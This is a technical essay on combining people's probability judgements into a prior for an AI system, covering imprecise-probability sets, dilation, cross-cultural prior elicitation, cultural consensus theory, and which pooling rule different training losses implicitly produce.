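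A set containing only Bill's and Sue's own distributions avoids the problem. Elkin and Pettigrew find that this smaller set meets every requirement on their list, including one about bets that members would regret. Levi preferred the convex set because each average is a possible way to resolve the dispute, and people who suspend judgement shouldn't rule such resolutions out. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that many authors assume convexity, though the definition of a set of priors doesn't require it.

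Sets do so well on these tests partly because they barely combine anything. Stewart and Ojea Quintana concede that in a sense this isn't aggregation, and they accept that it fails individualwise Bayesianity, the requirement about private information. The two forecasters in the earlier example each said 0.8 based on separate clues, so the set contains only 0.8, although the right answer given both clues is 0.94. Stewart and Ojea Quintana regard this as a virtue, since something only one person knows isn't common ground, but it wastes information if the prior is meant to be accurate.

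Sets also can't give some people's opinions more weight than others'. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine an expert who knows how the group will combine its opinions and submits an extreme opinion, which stretches the range to, say, 0.01 to 0.99. Robert Nau objected that the union of people's opinions can only grow as more people join, and that it reflects the least informative opinions. Stewart and Ojea Quintana answer that larger groups naturally have less common ground, and that a group should narrow the range by gathering evidence. They add that people often don't seek consensus with someone they consider badly informed.

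This is reasonable for a panel of scientists. It helps less with thousands of untrained raters, because one careless entry can set the end of a range. Leaving out the most extreme 5% of answers would fix that, but it would bring back the question of whose opinion counts, and some of the people left out might be right.

People may not recognise the same hypotheses. In *Radical Pooling and Imprecise Probabilities*, Ojea Quintana extends the idea of common ground to such cases, including scientific revolutions, by having people suspend judgement about which possibilities exist. Someone who had never thought of airborne spread would then not have to assign it zero probability.

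### Dilation

The range for droplets widens whether or not investigators find a cluster. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, use the term dilation for cases like this, where the range for an event widens whatever the result of an observation. It seems odd that evidence is certain to make a group's view less definite.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses a more extreme example from Roger White. You know nothing about a claim X. Someone who knows whether X is true writes the true statement, "X" or "not X", on the heads side of a fair coin, writes the false one on the tails side, and hides which side is which. The coin lands with "X" showing. Before the toss, the probability of heads was 0.5. Now a person certain of X would be certain of heads, and a person certain that X is false would be certain of tails.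 If your set contains every opinion about X, the probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1, as it would if "not X" had come up.

Defenders reply that the range doesn't show how each person's probability in the set changes. A's probability for droplets rises to 0.333 after the report and falls to 0.110 without it. B's falls to 0.085 after the report and rises to 0.305 without it. Each person's two possible figures, weighted by how likely that person thinks each outcome is, average exactly 0.15. Neither has reasoned badly. The wider range reflects their disagreement about what the report means for droplets, which was hidden when both gave 0.15.

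This reply explains the widening, but dilation can still lead to strange decisions. Suppose the hospital judges each purchase by the lowest expected saving in the set, and the screens now cost $12,000 but still save $100,000 if droplets are the main route. A and B both expect a saving of $15,000, so the hospital should buy the screens. The lowest expected saving falls to about $8,500 after the report, and to about $11,000 if there is no cluster, so the hospital would refuse the screens either way. By its present standards, it would do better not to look at the investigators' findings before deciding, even if they were free. As Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, this conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision.

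More data often reverse the widening. After four independent reports like the one about the diners, people's probabilities for droplets range from 0.012 to 0.157, and after ten, they are all below 0.003. But *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain models dilation also occurs in the limit as data accumulate.

### Sets too wide to learn

A set can also be so wide that evidence has no effect on its range, which philosophers call belief inertia. If we ignore droplets and let the probability of air against surfaces be anything strictly between 0 and 1, the odds could be any positive number. The report multiplies the odds by eight, but every positive number is eight times some other positive number, so the odds could still be any positive number afterwards. No finite amount of evidence of this kind would narrow the range.

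In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, Peter Walley was untroubled by this, because total ignorance seemed a trivial starting point and a slightly narrower set can learn. If the range runs from 0.001 to 0.999, four reports raise its lower end to 0.80. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* argues that the problem is much more general. Some philosophers favour sets because precise probabilities go beyond the evidence, so they want to include every distribution compatible with the evidence. Before there is much evidence, that includes almost every distribution, and inertia then affects nearly all beliefs. Vallinder concludes that one has to choose the initial set partly by personal judgement, which removes much of the advantage of a set over a single prior.

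This is less serious when pooling human opinions, because the set comes from a finite number of people. As long as nobody assigns a probability of 0 or 1, each of them can learn from evidence. Learning may still be slow, since a rater who puts the odds of air over surfaces at one to a billion needs about ten reports favouring air to reach even odds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another possible remedy, which is to remove members that gave very low probabilities to what happened. If the cut-off were a tenth of the best member's probability, A would drop out after three reports. But this would also remove A's opinions on every other subject, as a mixture with a single label nearly does.

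### How to act on a set

Often the system needs no special rule, because every prior in the set leads to the same choice. After one report, Christiano's search returns the surfaces text with A's prior and the air text with B's. After a second report of the same strength, it returns the air text with both priors, even though A and B still disagree. Elkin and Pettigrew, following Walley, recommend using sets to check whether a conclusion depends on whose prior one uses.

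When the priors favour different choices, several decision rules are available. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares them using an example in which a person must choose one of six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70.

| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Range of expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
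| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

- Γ-maximin, the rule the cautious hospital used, picks the option with the best worst case, which is bet 5.
- Γ-maximax picks the option with the best best case, which is bet 2.
- Interval dominance discards an option if its highest expected payoff is below another option's lowest. Bet 5 eliminates bet 4, and the other five bets remain.
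- Maximality discards an option if some other option is better under every prior in the set. This also removes bet 6, because bet 1 always has a slightly higher expected payoff, and leaves bets 1, 2, 3 and 5.
- E-admissibility, which Levi favoured, keeps only options that are best under at least one prior. This leaves bets 1, 2 and 3.

Whether bet 5 is acceptable depends on the rule. Γ-maximin selects it because it is the safest bet, but E-admissibility excludes it because, for every probability of heads, some other bet does better. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives sets of conditions that single out maximality and E-admissibility, so people can argue about the conditions instead of about examples.

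Γ-maximin is practical for an AI system because it usually selects one option. But it ranks each option by its lowest expected utility under any prior in the set, so with many raters a single pessimist could determine what the system does. The last three rules in the list leave fewer options as the set of priors narrows, but they often leave several. Somebody then has to choose among them, or the system has to ask.

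Adam Elga argued that no such rule can be satisfactory. His example is a coin of completely unknown bias and two bets offered one after the other. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other loses 10 on tails and wins 15 on heads. Someone who considers each bet alone may refuse both, because the expected value of each could be anywhere from −10 to 15. Yet accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga concluded that rational people must have precise probabilities.

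Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and others showed that some rules for sets do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Bradley and Steele object that Chandler's rule has counterintuitive results in other problems, and they defend rules that merely permit refusing both. A system that considers the two bets together won't refuse both under any of the five rules, because accepting both always pays 5 more than refusing both. A system that handles each bet separately, with no plan covering both, could still refuse both.

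## Differences between cultures

People who grew up in the same place or work in the same trade have often learned from the same sources, so their priors tend to resemble one another and differ from those of other communities. Measuring these differences requires a method that works the same way everywhere. Asking people for medians and quartiles works poorly because their answers depend on schooling and translation. Psychologists have a method that requires little of either.

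### Iterated reproduction

In iterated reproduction, a person copies something they have seen or heard, then copies the copy, and so on. Each copy drifts a little towards what the person expects. After enough rounds, the copies no longer depend on the original and reveal the person's prior.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener expects 80% of rhythms to be even and 20% to be uneven, and hears a rhythm correctly 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a rhythm is uneven is 37% if it sounded uneven and 10% if it sounded even. The listener then taps an uneven rhythm with that probability. If the original rhythm was uneven, the first copy is uneven 29% of the time, and the second copy, made from the first, is uneven 21% of the time. If the original was even, the first copy is uneven 18% of the time and the second 20%. With more copying, both figures approach 20%, the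 listener's prior for uneven rhythms.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) explains that the procedure works like Gibbs sampling, a standard way of drawing samples from a probability distribution. It works only if the listener chooses each rhythm in proportion to its posterior probability. In this example, a listener who always tapped the more probable rhythm would tap an even one every time, so a prior of 80% would look like 100%. The paper describes a way to tell whether a language model chooses in proportion to probability or always picks the most probable option.

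### A shared core with local variation

*Integer Ratio Priors on Musical Rhythm Revealed Cross-culturally by Iterated Reproduction* (2017) introduced the method for rhythms and compared people in the United States with members of an Amazonian society. *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music* (Jacoby, Polak and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 39 groups of 12 to 65 people in 15 countries. Participants tapped along to three clicks, randomly spaced in a repeating two-second cycle. They then heard their own tapping and copied that, for five rounds.

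In every group, the copies clustered around rhythms whose gaps form ratios of small whole numbers, but the groups differed in how much weight they gave each rhythm.

| Rhythm | Gaps in seconds | Where the peak was prominent |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | All 39 groups |
| 1:1:2 | 0.50, 0.50, 1.00 | All 39 groups |
| 2:2:3 | 0.57, 0.57, 0.86 | Traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana |
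| 3:3:2 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.50 | Musicians and dancers in African and Afro-diasporic traditions |
| 7:2:3 | 1.17, 0.33, 0.50 | Groups in Mali |

Many of the differences match local music. The 3:3:2 peak was strongest among dancers from the village of Sagele in Mali, and 46% of the excerpts the researchers recorded there featured that rhythm. Malian drummers had a peak at 7:2:3, and when the researchers played them that rhythm, they recognised it as Maraka, a popular dance piece.

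Nationality and language predicted people's priors much less well. Musicians, dancers and students in Mali speak nearly the same languages, but their priors differed clearly, and the students gave 3:3:2 much less weight than the other two groups. The researchers could not distinguish the priors of students in Japan and South Korea from those of students in the United States.

Jacoby and colleagues leave open whether the common core comes from an innate bias towards simple ratios or from music that uses those ratios for other reasons, such as the periodic way people move. They merged the copies from everyone in a group into one distribution, which is roughly a linear pool of the members' priors. If that distribution has two peaks, each member could have both, or some members could have one and the rest the other.

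A rhythm prior describes what a listener is likely to hear. Dancers in Mali and non-musicians in China hear different music, so their priors can differ and both be accurate. The same is true of some factual priors. A doctor in Mali should suspect malaria in a feverish patient more readily than a doctor in Sweden. But the two people with different priors about how an infection spreads disagreed about a single fact, so at most one of them could be mostly right. The rhythm study can't show how much people's beliefs about such facts vary, let alone their moral beliefs, which a tapping task doesn't measure.

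According to *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), researchers have used similar chains to measure human priors about categories, causal relationships, proportions and everyday quantities. These subjects are closer than rhythm to the hypotheses an AI system would need. Cross-cultural comparisons as broad as the one for rhythm would be useful for them too.

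### Estimating a shared answer from agreement alone

Anthropologists face a related problem when they study beliefs that people can put into words. They don't know the community's answers to their questions, or which people know those answers best. Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, set out, estimates both from the pattern of agreement. It makes three assumptions:

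- Every question has one answer that applies to everybody in the group.
- People answer independently, so they agree only because each of them tends to know the answer, or by chance.
- Each person has a fixed competence D, the probability of knowing the answer to any question. Someone who doesn't know guesses at random among the L options.

Two people i and j both know an answer with probability DᵢDⱼ. Otherwise at least one is guessing, and their answers match with probability 1/L. The probability that they agree is therefore

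DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) ÷ L

Suppose three people answer many true-or-false questions. The first agrees with the second on 86% of them and with the third on 81.5%, and the second and third agree on 78%. By the formula, the products of each pair's competences are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of the first person's competence, 0.81, so the first person's competence is 0.9. The second person's is then 0.8 and the third's is 0.7. With more people there are more equations than unknowns, and a statistical procedure finds the values that fit best.

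Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each answer. Two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.2 are right 90% and 60% of the time on true-or-false questions, including lucky guesses. If both say "true", the probability of "true" rises from 0.5 to 0.93. If they disagree, the first person's answer has a 0.86 probability of being correct. The calculation treats people as independent sources, so it is a multiplicative pool with a uniform prior.

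Romney and colleagues tested the theory on 41 students who answered 40 general knowledge questions. The competences estimated from the students' agreement with each other had a correlation of 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers. With only four students, two of whom had low competence, the method got 37 of the 40 answers right. With all 41, it gave only one wrong answer, but with high confidence, because most of the students thought that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

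The next test used data from a Guatemalan town, where 24 people had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. One pattern accounted for 69% of the variation in how people agreed, and the next strongest for 8%, so Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople shared one set of beliefs about contagion. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the two strongest patterns accounted for 23% and 20%. There was no shared answer to estimate, and the method is useful partly because it can detect this.

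17 of the 24 people said, wrongly, that polio is not contagious. Their average competence was 0.82, which makes each answer about ten times as probable if it is correct as if it is not. If everyone had that competence, a margin of ten answers would put the odds at more than ten billion to one in favour of the wrong answer. This would not trouble an anthropologist, because in the theory the "correct" answer is whatever the community believes. But an AI system that treated the result as medical evidence would be nearly certain of something false. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, and they are not, because people in one town learn about diseases from one another.

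### Several consensuses at once

Later versions of the theory allow for more than one set of answers. In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023), each person belongs to a group, called a culture, that has its own consensus. The model estimates the number of groups from the data. It also allows for people who favour one side or the ends of a rating scale.

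The original theory treats every question separately, so it can't predict a group's answer to a new one. Gürkan and Suchow describe each item with an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network that places similar things close together. Their model learns how each group's ratings depend on those numbers. It can then use a group's ratings of the healthiness of apples and crisps to estimate how the group would rate pears.

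They applied the model to 40 sets of ratings, covering technological risks, food, jokes, leaders, and first impressions of computer-generated faces. On average, it explained 33% of the variation with one consensus and 41% with several. The typical error fell only from 0.22 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average dataset had about five groups, and no dataset fitted best with only one. In the leadership data, demographic features did not explain who belonged to which group.

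These groups may not be communities in any ordinary sense. When Gürkan and Suchow removed the allowance for people who favour the ends or the middle of a scale, all the groups in the leadership data merged into one, and the explained variation fell only from 35% to 31%. When they removed differences in competence instead, the model produced ten groups. The number of cultures therefore depends heavily on which other explanations for disagreement the model includes.

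Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, applied a simpler version to a 2021 survey of 2,105 adults in the United States. They found four groups, which neither demographics nor location explained well. The groups' answers on how responsible it is to use AI to automate manufacturing jobs were 0.18, 0.75, 0.02 and 0.94, where higher numbers mean more responsible. The average weighted by group size is 0.36, which is not close to any group's answer. The two smallest groups gave answers near the ends of the scale on the most disputed item from each set of questions, so some of this division may reflect how people fill in surveys.

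### Facts and local conventions

Gürkan and Suchow use the term "intersubjective truth" for answers that are true because a group agrees on them. Anyone pooling priors has to treat questions with such answers differently from factual ones.

Suppose people in one town say that nine in ten hosts mind if a guest leaves food on the plate, and people in another town say that one in ten do. The average, five in ten, is wrong in both towns. A labelled mixture, which keeps both views and shifts weight toward the one that better fits the evidence, does no better if it treats them as competing claims about hosts in general. After one offended host in the first town, it would predict that most hosts in the second town mind too. More evidence from the first town would make that error worse.

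Beliefs about manners from different cultures no longer conflict once each hypothesis names a place. "Nine in ten hosts in this town mind" and "one in ten hosts in that town mind" are factual claims that can both be true. Evidence about one town then applies only to that town. It also makes sense to give local people's beliefs most of the weight on questions about their own manners, but not on questions such as whether polio is contagious.

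Statistics can't be used to tell whether the answer to a question depends on local custom, because one town divided over polio and two towns with different table manners can produce the same clusters of answers. A better test is whether people would still disagree if the question named a place. British and French drivers agree on which side of the road to use in Paris, but people who disagree about polio still disagree wherever the patient lives.

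Moral questions often fail this test too. Many people who think it is wrong to hit children think it is wrong in every country, and many who disagree also think their view applies everywhere. If a designer treats the question as a matter of local custom, both sides will feel that their views have been misdescribed, and the designer will have taken a position in moral philosophy. If the designer treats it as a question of fact, no dataset will show which side is right. A prior can at least record how many people in each place hold each view.

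### Whose beliefs get sampled

Many of the raters for a learned human prior would probably work online. Jacoby and colleagues found that students from different countries had priors more similar to each other, and to those of students in the United States, than other groups from the same countries did. Online participants showed the same pattern, though only in three countries. A developer who recruits online in fifteen countries could therefore get much less variety in priors than the number of countries suggests.

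Language models are an even cheaper source of opinions. Earlier work reviewed in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that five GPT models' answers to questions about values resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated people, and of people in more Western countries. A person's country explained about as much of the variation in closeness as 15 social characteristics combined, and the two together explained much more than either alone.

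Wightman and colleagues measured closeness by the distance between a person's answer and the model's most frequent answer. This measure favours moderate answers. If people spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that picks the middle scores 0.76 and one that picks an end scores 0.60, although neither reflects the spread. A high overall score therefore doesn't show that a model represents a population well, but comparisons between groups are still informative. The researchers also asked every question in English, which could favour some groups. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position models treated as politically neutral shifted with the language of the prompt. The shifts varied by topic, so no language had a fixed political lean.

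Asking a model to answer for a particular country brings its answers only a little closer to those of people from that country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international survey. It covered 13 countries, tried three ways of mentioning the country, and compared each answer with those of real respondents from that country. The table gives the distance from the human answers (lower is better).

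| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the user is from the country | 0.336 | 0.292 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| Asks the model to answer as a person from there | 0.313 | 0.291 | 0.309 | 0.297 |
| Asks how a person from there would answer | 0.270 | 0.293 | 0.291 | 0.283 |

When the question was in English and didn't mention a country, the distances were between about 0.31 and 0.37. The largest improvement reduced the distance by only about a fifth. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because each model gave one answer and people gave many. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, no single answer can get closer than 0.4. The improvements were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and smaller on trust in institutions and democracy.

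Models can also make a population look more united than it is. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied cultural consensus theory to survey respondents in ten countries and to the answers ten mostly older models gave on their behalf. On corruption and on science and technology, the models' answers agreed with one another more strongly than people's did. The models' consensus matched the human one on at least 80% of the corruption questions, but on fewer than half of the science and technology questions. On happiness, in countries with little ethnic diversity, the models' answers agreed much less than people's. The 60 sets of model answers came from only ten models with six prompts each, so they were not independent, which may have exaggerated the agreement.

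*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives a more extreme case. For each of 20 countries, two small models each played four people from that country and judged 310 moral dilemmas. Any two of the four agreed about 95% of the time. The strongest consensus that Romney and colleagues reported was in the Guatemalan data on contagion, where two people agreed about 84% of the time. It would be surprising if real people agreed more about moral dilemmas than about whether measles is contagious.

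### One global prior or one for each community

There is a strong case for a single global prior on factual questions. Polio spreads the same way everywhere, and a system that adjusted its belief to the user's nationality would repeat to users the mistakes already common in their countries. Wedgwood and colleagues similarly argue that a model asked if a 20-year-old woman in the United States is old enough to drive should give the same answer whether it is addressing, playing or describing her. A global prior can also draw on what each community has learned, including what others have overlooked.

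Combining priors across countries requires deciding how much each country counts. India and China dominate if every person has equal weight, but giving every country equal weight makes a person in Iceland count thousands of times as much as a person in India. Wightman and colleagues chose not to weight their respondents by national population, so that large countries wouldn't drive the results, but a system that has to predict how most people behave might need population weights.

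A global average is inaccurate for conventions and for facts that vary from place to place. A system advising a guest on table manners needs to account for which town the guest is in, but it may then treat everyone in the town as typical. If 70% of a community holds some view, a system that assumes every member holds it will be wrong about 30% of them. Wedgwood and colleagues cite earlier findings that prompts naming a country can lead a model to reason in stereotypes, and that using models in place of human participants can misrepresent the groups the models stand in for.

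The choice of community also matters. A rhythm prior for "Mali" would predict the dancers' taste reasonably well and the students' badly. Researchers disagree about how much values depend on country. Wightman and colleagues report that Fischer and Schwartz hold that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues hold that nations have a stronger effect than demographic differences within them. Broader divisions look no more reliable. *Clash of Languages* found that the languages in which models behaved most alike often belonged to different "civilizations" in Samuel Huntington's scheme.

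A layered model, which shrinks its estimates for poorly measured groups towards a common value, can represent both what groups share and how they differ. It can also start with its estimate for a person's community and adjust it as that person answers questions. If demographics predict people's groups as poorly as they did in Gürkan and Suchow's data, a few answers may reveal more about a person than their nationality does. But Gürkan and Suchow's model puts each person in only one group, and they acknowledge that people move between several. Someone might follow their village's rules at a family wedding and their office's rules the next morning, so the system would need to know the occasion as well as the person.

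## Which pooling rule a trained model applies

A developer who trains one network on many people's answers applies a pooling rule to them, even without choosing one. The rule depends on what the developer asks people for and on the loss, the number that training minimizes.

Suppose 90% of raters think a claim is 1% likely to be true, and the other 10% think it is 90% likely. The network's input includes the claim but not the rater's identity, so it outputs one probability for all of them. The table shows what it learns if all raters answer equally often and training reaches the lowest possible loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to a rater's answer.

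| What raters supply | Loss | Probability the network learns |
|---|---|---|
| "True" or "false", drawn at random using the rater's own probability | Log loss | 9.9% |
| A probability | Squared error | 9.9% |
| A probability | Squared error on the log-odds | 2.0% |
| A probability | Absolute error | 1% |
| Whichever of "true" and "false" they find more likely | Log loss | 10% |
| The same, but the developer keeps only the majority's answer | Log loss | 0% |

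In the first row, the share of "true" answers is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.099. Log loss is lowest when the network's probability equals that share, so the network learns the linear pool. In the third row, the raters' log-odds are −4.60 and 2.20. Their weighted average is −3.92, or a probability of 2.0%, which is the logarithmic pool for a yes-or-no claim. A network trained on absolute error learns the median.

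The 10% in the fifth row is the share of raters who believe the claim, and it is close to the linear pool's result only by coincidence. If every rater thought the claim 40% likely, the linear pool would give 40%, but nobody would answer "true", so the network would learn 0%.

The two pools differ much more when probabilities are very small. The data also determine the weights, so a rater who supplies ten times as many answers as another has ten times the influence.

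### Two directions of one divergence

Both pools follow from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure behind Cooke's calibration score:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(h) ln [P(h) ÷ Q(h)]

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. If outcomes really follow P, it is the extra log loss that someone can expect from forecasting Q instead of P. The order matters. With the two opinions about the claim, the divergence is 2.2 if the 1% opinion comes first and 3.8 if the 90% opinion does.

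Suppose we look for the distribution P with the smallest weighted sum of KL(Pᵢ || P) over all the people i. When we write out the sum, P appears only in the expression −Σ [w₁P₁(h) + … + wₙPₙ(h)] ln P(h). The part in brackets is the linear pool, L, so we can rearrange the whole sum as

Σ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ || P) = Σ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ || L) + KL(L || P)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on P, and the second is smallest when P equals L. The linear pool therefore minimises the sum.

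Now put P first. The sum becomes Σ P(h) [ln P(h) − Σ wᵢ ln Pᵢ(h)]. If G is the logarithmic pool and c is its rescaling constant, the weighted average of people's logarithms is ln G(h) − ln c. This gives

Σ wᵢ KL(P || Pᵢ) = KL(P || G) + ln c

which is smallest when P equals G. Koliander and colleagues prove the same result for continuous quantities.

Both results hold for A and B's opinions about the infection. When their beliefs come first in the divergence, the average is 0.399 for the linear pool and 0.442 for the logarithmic pool. When the pool comes first, the average is 0.641 for the linear pool and 0.598 for the logarithmic pool.

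Training on people's answers with log loss minimises the sum with people's beliefs first, apart from a constant. The loss would be infinite if the network gave zero probability to something a person believed, so it has to give every view some probability. The sum with P first arises when the system generates hypotheses itself. Suppose its reward is the average logarithm of the raters' probabilities for each hypothesis it proposes, plus the entropy of its proposals, a measure of how varied they are. Its expected reward is then minus the sum with P first, so it learns the logarithmic pool. Without the entropy bonus, it would propose only the hypothesis with the highest geometric mean of the raters' probabilities.

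### Scoring rules and their matching pools

A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score and the quadratic (Brier) score are both proper. If raters draw their answers at random from their own beliefs, the combined answers follow the linear pool. The linear pool is then the best forecast under any proper rule, so replacing log loss with another proper score would not change what the network learns.

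Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match scoring rules to pools in a different way. Let S(P) be the score that someone who believes P expects from reporting it. The gradient of S lists how fast S changes with each probability. The matching pool is the distribution at which this gradient equals the weighted average of the gradients at people's individual distributions. For the quadratic score, each entry of the gradient is twice the probability, so averaging gradients means averaging probabilities. For the logarithmic score, each entry is one plus the logarithm of the probability, so averaging gradients gives the logarithmic pool.

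Neyman and Roughgarden explain the match by imagining that you subcontract a forecast to experts. A client pays you according to a scoring rule, and you pay each expert their weight times what their own forecast would earn under the same rule. Forecasting the matching pool gives you the highest guaranteed profit, which is the same whatever happens. With the logarithmic score and the raters above, forecasting 2.0% earns you a profit of 0.22 whether the claim is true or false. Forecasting 9.9% earns 1.84 if the claim is true but 0.14 if it is false.

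So training with log loss can produce a linear pool, even though the logarithmic score matches the logarithmic pool. In ordinary training, raters' beliefs generate the answers and the developer scores the network's forecast. Neyman and Roughgarden instead score the experts' forecasts, and their pool is the distribution P under which those forecasts would be least wrong. This pool minimizes the divergence with P first.

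They regard the choice of scoring rule as a value judgement. The difference between 0.01 and 0.001 matters a lot under the logarithmic score but very little under the quadratic score. A prior over many hypotheses needs accurate small probabilities, which favours the logarithmic score. But the pool that matches it is also sensitive to differences between the small probabilities people report, and untrained raters may not intend those differences.

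A result from Koliander and colleagues covers regression on other scales. If the loss is the squared difference between transformed probabilities, averaging the transformed probabilities and then reversing the transformation minimizes it. The resulting probabilities may need rescaling to sum to one, and the rescaled distribution doesn't necessarily have the lowest loss among distributions that sum to one.

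### What the learned human prior would do

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes has one network predict the logarithm of people's prior for a text Z, and another predict the logarithm of the probability they give to an answer if they accept Z. She doesn't specify the loss. With squared error, a common choice for regression, the first network would learn

Σ wᵢ ln Pᵢ(Z)

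This is the logarithm of the logarithmic pool, apart from the constant that doesn't affect the search. A developer could therefore adopt the logarithmic pool, along with its veto, just by fitting a regression.

The system might combine people's forecasts by a different rule than their priors. Language models usually train on sampled answers with log loss, which would make the network for forecasts a linear pool.

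Pooling priors and forecasts separately also isn't the same as pooling whole people. A linear pool of whole people gives each text a score of

Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(Z) × Pᵢ(data | Z)

whereas separate pools average the priors, average the forecasts and multiply the two averages. The scores differ whenever people who find a text plausible also tend to think that it predicts the data unusually well or badly.

The logarithmic rule only multiplies, so without rescaling, the way the factors are grouped would make no difference. But the forecasts for each question have to be rescaled to sum to one. The rescaling constant is larger when people disagree more about what a text predicts, so it varies from text to text and can change which text ranks first.

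The dispute about serving spoons shows the size of these effects. In that dispute, A and B also disagree about how likely the report is under the surfaces hypothesis.

| How the system pools | Surfaces | Droplets | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, whole people | 0.446 | 0.083 | 0.471 |
| Linear, priors and forecasts separately | 0.323 | 0.101 | 0.575 |
| Logarithmic, whole people | 0.205 | 0.217 | 0.579 |
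| Logarithmic, separately, with forecasts rescaled | 0.267 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| Logarithmic for priors, linear for forecasts | 0.290 | 0.194 | 0.516 |

Squared error on log priors and log loss on forecasts would produce the last row. The probability of surfaces more than doubles between the lowest row and the highest, although neither A's beliefs nor B's change.

The differences grow with the amount of data. Suppose half the raters read an ambiguous text in a way that gives each of ten correct answers a probability of 0.9, and the other half read it in a way that gives each 0.1. A linear pool of whole people gives all ten answers together a probability of 0.17. If the system instead pools the forecasts one question at a time, each answer gets 0.5, and all ten together get about 0.001. A rival text that everyone reads the same way, and that gives each answer 0.6, gives all ten together 0.006.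 If the two texts have equal priors, the ambiguous one ends up 29 times as probable as its rival when the system pools whole people, but only about a sixth as probable when it pools forecasts separately.

Penalising ambiguity may be good, because people will later have to use the winning text to answer new questions. Pooling each person's forecasts as a whole is also harder, because nobody can forecast a billion answers. The network would need to know which rater it was imitating and fill in that person's missing forecasts.

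### Comparing texts in pairs

Barnes considers it unreasonable to ask people for log probabilities, and suggests having them compare pairs of texts. A developer would typically fit these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. This gives each text a score u and assumes that people choose text a over text b with probability

e^u(a) ÷ (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

If one person made every choice, picking each option with probability proportional to its plausibility, the differences in scores would equal the differences in that person's log priors, as the search for Z requires.

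But when raters have different opinions and each always picks the text they find more plausible, the fitted gap measures only how many raters prefer a text, not how strongly they prefer it. If there are only two texts and 90% of raters pick the first, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

If everyone picks the same text, as they might with the two descriptions of a husky, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so there is no best value. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a solution. The gap then depends on the strength of the penalty, so a technical setting would determine how much evidence it takes to overcome people's common sense.

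Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. They study preferences between chatbot answers, but the proof uses only which option people pick, so it applies equally to judgements of plausibility.

Suppose 60% of raters rank air above droplets and droplets above surfaces, while 40% rank droplets above surfaces and surfaces above air. If raters compare only texts about air and droplets, air gets the higher score. If the developer adds a text about surfaces, raters prefer air in 60% of its comparisons on average and droplets in 70%, because everyone prefers droplets to surfaces. Droplets now score higher than air, although nobody has changed their mind. A search that generates many candidate texts could therefore change the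 ranking of the leading ones by adding weaker ones.

Raters can also exploit this by misreporting their beliefs. If the 60% pretended to find surfaces more plausible than droplets, the average for droplets would fall to 40%, and air would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda counts are known to reward such misreporting.

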